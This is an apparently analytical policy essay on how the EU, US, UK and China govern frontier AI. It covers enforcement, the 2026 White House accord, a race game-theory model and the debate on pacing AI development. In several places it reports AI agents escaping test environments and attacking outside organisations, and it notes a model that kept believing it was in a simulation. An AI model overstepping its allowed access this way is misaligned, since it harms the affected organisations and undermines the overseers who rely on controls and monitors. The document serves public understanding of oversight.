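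The Commission is now testing how far its powers extend in cases where AI agents escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. These include an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

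Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies in public. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials are therefore asking about the conditions under which companies build and test models, as well as the products they sell.

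On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters relayed the report the same day (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

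Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubt this because both happened during testing, which the Act exempts. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that other legal experts had raised the wider question of how far the EU's powers extend when Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test.

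Both sides have some support. The exemption is plainly worded, and without it a university could face paperwork for every experiment. Yet the Act also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from *development*, a duty that would mean little if everything before a sale were exempt. The Commission's guidelines treat the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it is hard to apply to a laboratory test that escaped.

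The exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale, so the Commission may have a stronger case for authority over further tests of a model that Europeans can already buy than over tests of one that no customer has used. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments on models that the Commission has no authority over. Legislators could close that gap for large models without regulating universities, because few universities can afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

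### How company policy became the template

Anthropic wrote in February that it had wanted from the start for policies like its own to become industry standards or inform legislation, and it counts the laws in California and New York and the EU's code among its successes. Williams and Freund likewise describe company frameworks as a foundation for all three. California's legislators acknowledge the frameworks in the law itself, finding that major developers had already made them "an industry best practice" but that the developers' reporting was inconsistent.

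The ten subjects in SB 53 cover nearly everything in the Frontier Model Forum's outline, from thresholds to governance, and add internal use. Neither list includes the decision to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, finds a consensus forming around this type of law. It also lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and Illinois has since enacted one.

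Legislators needed something that developers could do, and frameworks already existed, so borrowing from companies does not by itself show that they captured the process. California's legislators also pursued stronger measures. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they started training it. The bill would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a company that broke the law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could create a false sense of security.

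Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. California State Assembly staff described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The veto of SB 1047 was a decision in Bachrach and Baratz's terms, but it may also have shaped later bills. A legislator who had watched that bill fail had good reason to leave duties that apply before training out of the next one, which would be a case of anticipated reactions. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the 2025 bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

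Researchers were studying this kind of influence before any of the three laws was in force. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked which companies were influencing policy, how they were doing it, and what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often (15 of 17), followed by advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10), the management of information (9), the media (7) and the social status of people in the industry (7).

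These counts record what well-placed people thought was happening in 2024, not how much influence any channel had, and 17 people who study AI policy may share the same assumptions. The counts are still useful here because the experts worried that capture could lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. A law based on company frameworks could be weak or neglect some goals even if it is better than no law.

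Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety techniques such as evaluations and alignment methods may reduce risk while also directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If a company has invented the tests and has the only staff who can run them, a legislator will find it natural to require those tests and hard to require anything else. This mechanism is plausible for capability thresholds, but Yew and Judge show only that the techniques can influence regulators. A claim that they influenced SB 53 would need evidence from the people who drafted it.

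*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The paper also found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. These findings cover only what commenters cited to federal agencies, and they reveal little about agenda-setting because people comment after an agency has chosen its question.

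### When legislators do decide "not at all"

The AI Act shows that legislators can ban a technology outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited practices including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply even if a company has written a good framework or can show that its rivals engage in the same practices.

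Even these bans apply only to selling a system, putting it into service or using it. A company could build a social scoring system in its laboratory without breaking the ban. That makes sense when the harm comes from use, as it does with social scoring, but it makes less sense for a model that could escape or be stolen.

These practices were also easier for legislators to ban than frontier training would be. Social scoring can be described in a paragraph, and the objection to it does not depend on a forecast. Like the 2023 letter, a ban on dangerous general-purpose models would face the problem of defining a system before it exists. The threshold of 10^25 operations can identify models that deserve scrutiny, but it would be a crude basis for prohibiting them.

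American environmental law provides a way to consider whether a project should go ahead without deciding the answer in advance. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency that plans a major project, or is deciding whether to permit one, must study its significant environmental effects and compare alternatives, including "no action". For example, an agency considering a permit for a copper mine must describe what would happen if it refused, so that the public can compare the valley with and without the mine.

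From 1978, the requirement to consider a no-action alternative was in regulations written by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Congress added a mention of that alternative to the statute in 2023, and the council withdrew its regulations in 2025, so agencies now work from the statute and their own procedures. The 2023 wording slightly favors going ahead, because it specifically requires agencies to consider the negative environmental effects of not doing so.

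Federal environmental review doesn't oblige an agency to choose the best option. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the law prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency can find that a valley would be better off without a mine and still approve the mine. The agency can also define the project's purpose so that refusal looks absurd. If the purpose is to produce copper from that valley, taking no action will always fail to achieve it. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies' choices about what to study. Critics also blame these reviews for delaying useful projects, including clean energy, for years.

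The law does not apply to a private training run that needs no federal money or permission. A review of a new data centre might cover its water and electricity, but not what the company plans to train there. Legislators could still easily borrow the idea for a framework law, by requiring a developer to compare training a planned model with not training it, waiting six months, or training a smaller one. Executives who wanted to proceed would probably describe the alternatives unfavourably, but an outside critic could then attack their written reasoning. In Schattschneider's terms, the requirement would change the bias of the procedure without dictating the result.

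### Transparency first, and notice before training

The usual defence of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it is that regulators should learn before they prohibit. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its models had passed its own biology threshold supports his argument. A legislature that had fixed that threshold in law would have had at least as much trouble applying it and would have been slower to revise it.

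Transparency laws also help create the evidence for stronger laws. Before SB 53, officials had no regular account of the risks from models that companies used only internally. Now they should receive one about four times a year. Complying with these laws also takes little work. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports already contain broadly what SB 53 requires in its quarterly summaries.

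This argument supports starting with transparency more strongly than it supports stopping there. The value of a warning depends on whether somebody can act on it. If California received an alarming summary, the governor could make calls and legislators could draft a bill, but the company could finish its training run before the bill passed. Legislators could give an official a narrow emergency power, such as ordering a 30-day halt that a court must confirm. A timid official might use this power too often, and a politically motivated one might use it against a company the government disliked, but a short limit and a quick hearing would reduce both risks.

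Earlier notice would help even without such a power. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge lists things that developers could disclose. He argues that governments otherwise first hear about a powerful model when its developer announces it, so they have little time to prepare and may overreact. With notice, official testers could set aside staff for when training ends, and security agencies could help protect the computers during the run.

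Belfield also explains how officials could check what companies report. He wants companies to share, among other things, the length of a training run, the computation and data it uses, and the expected ability of the model. These should be consistent with each other, because developers know roughly how much data and computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a company reported an enormous run but expected only a modest model, officials would have a reason to ask questions. They could also compare the forecast with the finished model to learn how far to trust the next forecast.

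Companies have to work out nearly all of this before spending so much money, which weakens any objection to the paperwork. Their concern about secrecy is more serious. A rival could use a start date and a quantity of computation to estimate when to expect a new product and roughly how good it will be, and a thief could use details of security. Belfield proposes publishing little of the sensitive material and giving the rest to governments in confidence. That protects the company, but the public would have to rely on officials to ask the right questions.

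President Biden's 2023 order required some notice of this kind in the United States until President Trump revoked it. The EU's notification rule is the nearest surviving equivalent among the three laws, but officials mainly learn from it that a model will be large. New York may be able to go further without a new law. The RAISE Act allows the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and developers already have to file a statement before they develop a frontier model there. The office could try to require that statement to include the next model's expected size, abilities and safeguards. Developers might well challenge such a rule in court, and they would not need permission to proceed, but a public official would see the plan before the company had spent most of the money.

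## National AI strategies and the White House accord of 2026

In a national AI strategy, a government can decide whether it wants frontier AI models at all before it spends money or drafts rules. The United States, Britain and China all published strategies in 2025, and in September 2026 President Trump added an accord with six technology companies. All three governments want more AI, but they differ over who should build it and what to do about the dangers.

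### Goals, and the choices on offer

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in 2025, states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It describes the prize as "global dominance" in AI and compares the contest to the space race. The plan calls for cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies quickly, and selling American AI to allies.

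The plan leaves many decisions to officials, such as which regulations to drop and how to get more computing power to universities. The advisers favour models whose weights anyone can download, but write that whether to release one is "fundamentally up to the developer". They do not recommend leaving any system unbuilt.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, treats the unpredictability of frontier AI systems as an obstacle to using them and doesn't discuss it as an objection to training them. The plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict, so it recommends that the government fund research to let the armed forces and others rely on AI when lives are at stake. Someone more worried about these systems could conclude from the same facts that developers should understand one model before training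 a stronger one.

Britain's strategy began as advice from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. "Our goal should be a thriving domestic AI ecosystem," he writes in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). He wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Ministers endorsed all 50 of his recommendations, 48 in full and two in part, according to Edwin Coe's *The Law and AI*. They can choose, for example, how much computing the state should own, how much to leave to private firms in Britain, and how much to use abroad. Again, not building isn't one of the options, though Clifford does argue for building. If AI progress slows, Britain will still benefit from the data centres and the skills. If it continues, a country with its own leading companies will have a say in how AI develops, including its safety. He calls this an "asymmetric bet", because investing too little seems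 much riskier to him than investing too much.

This is a reasonable bet for a medium-sized country, because the danger from American and Chinese models would hardly change if Britain gave up frontier AI entirely. But Clifford compares more British investment with less and treats what other countries do as fixed. He doesn't consider whether Britain could do more good by pressing the larger powers to slow down, and a stake in the industry would be worth little if AI went catastrophically wrong. The British government also doesn't see itself as racing those powers on every front. A year later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said of data centres, "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

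China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI Plus initiative in August 2025. Its main targets are more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, leading to an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. Officials choose which sectors to push and how. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders included the initiative in their proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

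The State Council also wants better models, but China could meet most of these targets by deploying its existing models more widely. This fits poorly with the American view of China as a rival racing for dominance. Published targets are weak evidence of intentions, though, because a government that hoped to overtake the United States would not need to announce it.

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai three days after Trump's plan came out. The Action Plan says AI can be an "international public good" and proposes common standards, shared infrastructure and help for poorer countries. It also calls for risk assessments and stricter management of riskier systems, but does not propose that any country refrain from building them.

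Although industrial strategies are meant to promote an industry and can't be expected to argue for closing it down, all three governments also promise to manage AI's dangers. None names a condition under which it would want a developer to stop.

### Restrictions on making and on use

The American plan's strictest limits on AI development apply to other countries. Trump's advisers want to enforce export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment more tightly, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. They also suggest using features that reveal a chip's location to keep chips out of rival countries. American officials therefore already believe that a government can slow AI training in other countries by controlling hardware.

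The main domestic restrictions are on use and on regulators. Federal agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Agencies that fund AI projects should also consider whether a state's AI rules would make the money less effective, and may give that state less. This is the kind of inducement Bachrach and Baratz described, since a legislator who proposed licences for training runs could put her state's grants at risk. Any deterrent was limited, because the advisers exempt "prudent" laws, and California and New York still passed their laws later that year.

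China's binding rules for chatbots, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register, so officials can in practice block a launch. The Chinese government therefore has more power to refuse a release than the American federal government, though this power does not cover training. It uses the power largely to control what chatbots tell people.

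Clifford thought it "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". In a progress report a year later, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), UK ministers counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. They reported that the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangerous AI abilities, had £240 million and more than 100 researchers, and had tested 30 frontier models. They did not explain how they would regulate the developers of those models, whom the institute can warn but has no power to stop.

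In November 2026 Britain signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which does cover training. The signatories are nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise for the whole life of a model.

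Britain has at least left itself room to reopen the question, because a government could write a standard under which it refuses some training runs. For now, the developers have promised to install a brake, but there is no agreement on when to use it. Neither the United States nor China signed.

### The executive order of June 2026

For a few weeks in the spring, Washington seemed to be moving towards tighter control of AI. In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute took this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Later that month the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI, then abruptly postponed the signing. He signed a nearly identical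 version on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, highlights two differences between the May draft and the signed order. One is a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. The other is how long the government could have access to a powerful model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR. Dahl's method would work well here, because the parties wanted different numbers and the result moved most of the way towards the industry's. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's adviser David Sacks reportedly spoke to the president before the postponement, but this doesn't establish that their calls caused the change.

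*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets the goal as "to promote AI innovation and security by working collaboratively with the private sector". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough of cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask about a model still under development, give the government early access, and help choose which partners get the model next. The order does not require a developer to change its plans if a model is covered.

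The order mentions official permission to build AI only to make clear that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Congress could still create a licence, but an agency could not cite this section as authority for one.

In *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*, Vilas Dhar (2026), who runs a philanthropic foundation, objects mainly to how the government would make its decisions. He points out that the order provides for no comment period or hearing and lets the companies help design the framework that applies to them. He thinks fear of China has led Washington to treat speed as a substitute for consent. Publishing cyberattack tests would help attackers, so there is good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to the design of the framework,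 and officials could have held a public hearing on it.

### The White House accord, line by line

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing followed both a series of security failures, in which AI models got into outside systems, and suggestions from technology leaders that the industry should slow down or risk losing control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

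The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The signatories say they aim "to build a positive future for the American people and the world". The rest is a statement of responsibility, four layers of controls and audits, and about two sentences on what comes later.

| Part | What the companies agree to | What they leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely | Who deals with risks that arise from all the companies together |
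| First layer | Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking | What result would end a training run |
| Second layer | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Whether executives can overrule the team |
| Third layer | An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls | Who chooses the auditor, and whether the public sees the findings |
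| Fourth layer | An independent committee of the board that oversees all this work | Whether the committee can cancel a model |
| Meetings | Regular talks to update standards and best practices | Whether anyone else takes part |
| Future law | "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" | Who would propose a law, and when |

The accord improves on some earlier promises. Companies agree to bring in an outside auditor, whereas the Seoul commitments didn't require them to involve outsiders in their risk assessments. The accord's first layer also covers training, which many company frameworks treat lightly.

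However, the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company intends its monitor to alert staff within an hour whenever a model in training tries to break into another system. If the model tries every day and the alert always arrives within the hour, the auditor can report that the control works perfectly. Her task doesn't include judging whether anyone should keep training such a model. Five of these six companies had signed the Seoul promise not to develop some models at all. In September they neither withdrew nor repeated it.

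Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could easily show that it meant the four layers by copying them into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, which would make them enforceable under that law.

The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote only that a law "may make sense". This is weaker than the wording in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), where President Biden's officials called an earlier set of voluntary commitments from AI companies "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

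On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on a particular kind of future system. In the government's new vocabulary, that sounds like a ban on all AI, including existing tools such as spam filters. Nothing suggests that Trump chose the term to create this confusion, but anyone who now takes the demand to a federal agency will first have to explain what it means.

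The signatories read the accord differently. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had argued for a slower pace, called the accord only "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended.

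Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" This summary is mostly fair, but it omits the outside audits. It is uncertain how much difference these will make. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that similar controls had not stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face.

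### The race as a game between two states

The American plan is based on the assumption that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Whether this is true depends on how dangerous the AI systems are and whether each country can verify what the other is doing, and a simple game-theory model shows how.

Two states each decide whether to build a much more powerful AI system or hold off. If both hold off, each scores 0. A state that builds alone gains 10 from its lead, and the other loses 10. If both build, neither has a lead, and each gains 4 from the technology itself. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100, no matter whose system caused it. A catastrophe is more likely if both build, because there are two systems and each team is in a hurry.

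Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent if one state builds and 8 per cent if both do. A state that builds alone scores 10 − 4 = 6, and its rival scores −10 − 4 = −14. If both build, each scores 4 − 8 = −4. The table gives the scores for other levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if one builds, if both build | Rival holds off: score for building, for holding off | Rival builds: score for building, for holding off | Best choice |
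|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 9, 0 | 2, −11 | Build |
| 4%, 8% | 6, 0 | −4, −14 | Build |
| 12%, 20% | −2, 0 | −16, −22 | Do what the rival does |
| 12%, 30% | −2, 0 | −26, −22 | Hold off |

The race argument is correct when the risk is lowest, because each state does best by building and both end up better off than if neither had.

At 4 and 8 per cent, each state still does best by building, no matter what the other does. But when both build, each ends up with −4 instead of the 0 it would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. As with the 2023 letter, the objection to stopping alone does not apply to both stopping.

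At 12 and 20 per cent, each state wants to build only if it expects the other to, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other won't. In the last row, holding off is best even if the rival builds, because a second system would add 18 points of risk and building it is worth only 14 (4 from the technology and 10 that the state avoids losing).

Verification matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states agree to hold off, and each has some chance of catching the other cheating early enough to start building too. A state that cheats undetected scores 6, and one that is caught ends up in the ordinary race at −4. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 60 per cent, where the expected gain (0.4 × 6) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 4), so inspectors don't have to be perfect. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, a state that keeps the agreement has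 an expected score of −8 against a rival that is certain to cheat. The agreement therefore beats an open race as long as the chance that the rival cheats is below one half.

These figures are invented, but they show what a government would need to find out. Inspectors could track the chips used for large training runs, perhaps with the location features that Trump's advisers want for export controls. But inspections might expose commercial and military secrets, and smaller runs are easier to hide. An undetected lead might also be worth much more than 10. If it were worth 40, cheating in the second row would be the better choice unless the chance of detection were at least 90 per cent.

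The risk itself is harder to estimate, and Trump's advisers offer no figure for it. They describe what the United States would gain if it won and lose if it didn't, and promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". In effect, they assume the first row of the table. They may be right, but the conclusion changes completely across the range of risk estimates that informed people take seriously.

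They could answer that China's system is the dangerous one, because China would build it less carefully or use it to dominate others. If so, losing the race would be worse, but winning would protect the United States only if it could then keep China from building a dangerous system of its own. Export controls might delay China, but if it is desperate to catch up, it may take more risks.

The game also leaves out that real states can slow down without stopping, and can watch each other for years and respond, which makes cooperation easier. China's government may also value a lead less than Washington assumes, which would make a bargain easier to reach.

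In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Whether elected governments have settled the matter

The best defence of these strategies is that somebody has to choose a country's direction, and voters gave that job to their governments. Trump's party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order and support AI development, and he did so after winning the election. Andrews reports in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that Trump's officials then wrote the plan after extensive public comment from universities, civil society and industry. In Britain, ministers presented Clifford's plan to Parliament and responded to every recommendation.

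People in free societies may also generally build things without permission, and those who want a ban have to persuade a legislature, which they can still try to do. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Sanders and Casar have announced a bill that includes a pause, and that members of both parties have drafted a Great American AI Act. The signatories of an open letter have no comparable mandate, even if they include Nobel laureates. On this view, the strategies leave out the question of whether to build because voters have already answered it in an election, and a government doesn't have to reargue it in every document.

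This is a strong argument for the direction of the American plan. Democratic legitimacy doesn't require a government to be right, or to list the options it rejected. But the mandate is thin. Voters in 2024 chose between two candidates on prices, immigration and much else, and neither proposed halting frontier training. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban. That counts in favour of building, but the accord's standards are voluntary.

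The election mandate is a weaker defence of the growth plan in Britain, because the mandate also covered regulation. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced a bill to do this when they published their progress report in January 2026.

An appeal to elections can justify only the president's choice in the accord to leave the companies in charge. Voters never chose Google's or Meta's board to decide how much risk the public should bear. An elected government can delegate that decision, as governments do with other technical matters, but it normally sets limits and keeps a way to take the decision back. Trump did neither in the accord, although Congress can do both. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so they would need another defence, such as the prosperity they hope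 AI will bring.

People in other countries also can't vote in American elections. If the shared risk in the game is real, an American government can get its own voters' consent to take that risk and still impose it on everyone else. Every large country is in the same position, so this is more a reason for international agreement than a criticism of any one government.

### The five questions

The table classifies the documents themselves. Chinese rules on public chatbots and the Paris Declaration are separate texts and don't affect it.

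| Question | US plan and June order | UK plan and update | China's two plans | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should this system be trained at all? | Answered with reasons: America must win the race | Answered with reasons: Britain needs a stake | Assumed: AI drives development | Assumed: companies monitor models they are already training |
| Who decides? | Answered with reasons: developers, because bureaucracy would smother AI | Assumed: developers, until ministers explain how they will regulate | Assumed: the state directs and developers build | Assumed: each company |
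| Which harms count? | Assumed: mostly threats to national security | Assumed: the "most significant risks" | Assumed: a broad range of safety and security risks | Assumed: mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack |
| How much risk is tolerable? | Assumed: low enough to justify a race | Answered with reasons: underinvesting looks riskier | Assumed: officials can manage it by grading systems | Assumed: whatever remains after the controls |
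| What follows if others go ahead? | Answered with reasons: build faster and restrict their chips | Answered with reasons: secure a share of the industry | Absent | Absent: the promises don't depend on rivals |

None of the twenty answers leaves its question open. The June order comes closest because it names an official and a test whose result can be "no", but the official decides only whether a model is covered. Despite their gaps, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain more ways to stop a training run than any of these governments' strategies.

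Trump heard the demand to slow down and rejected it in public, so the American refusal is a decision rather than a non-decision. The accord is harder to classify. Industry leaders had suggested slowing down shortly before the meeting, but they signed a promise to monitor themselves while developing AI at whatever speed they chose. They may have discussed the pace of development and disagreed, or agreed that only Congress could deal with it, or the president may have made clear beforehand that he did not want to hear about it. Only the last would fit Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a stifled demand, and establishing it would require the invitations, the drafts or an account from someone who attended.

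## The autumn 2026 debate on slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on how fast the companies should go. Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The White House accord that six executives signed two months later did not address this subject. The statement had 1,171 signatures at one early count, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later saw 1,324. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders, among them Dario Amodei.

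They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

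The statement asks for much less than the 2023 letter did. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

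Sam Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the wording of the demand, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bachrach and Baratz's work on power raises the question of whether anyone removed a stronger request. Answering it would require an earlier draft or an account from someone who argued for a stronger request. The text may instead be mild because a thousand people at rival companies had to be willing to sign it.

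### Two companies pause

Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a mistake in setting up an outside firm's test. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 had continued to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not.

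Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused some reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had paused for two weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

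Within about two months, both companies had briefly and separately paused, which their industry had called impractical since 2023. Neither lost its place among the leaders. But each paused only after its models had attacked somebody, and each decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

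### From blocking releases to blocking training

Amodei's proposals changed considerably between June and November. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks, but it would have no power over training. Amodei thought stricter measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

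American officials could already hold back some releases. Fortune reported that by late July, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. The June proposal would have formalised that kind of power and added safeguards against political favouritism.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the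 entire internet, though this is one informed person's forecast.

Amodei's plan had three steps, which need not come in order. First, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, a barrier that only a government can remove.

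Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, and then Washington called it a hoax.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part, with five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. *Risk assessment requirements.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
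2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. This comes with a power to block both releases and internal training.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders work inside the company with employee-like access.
4. *A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.* A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
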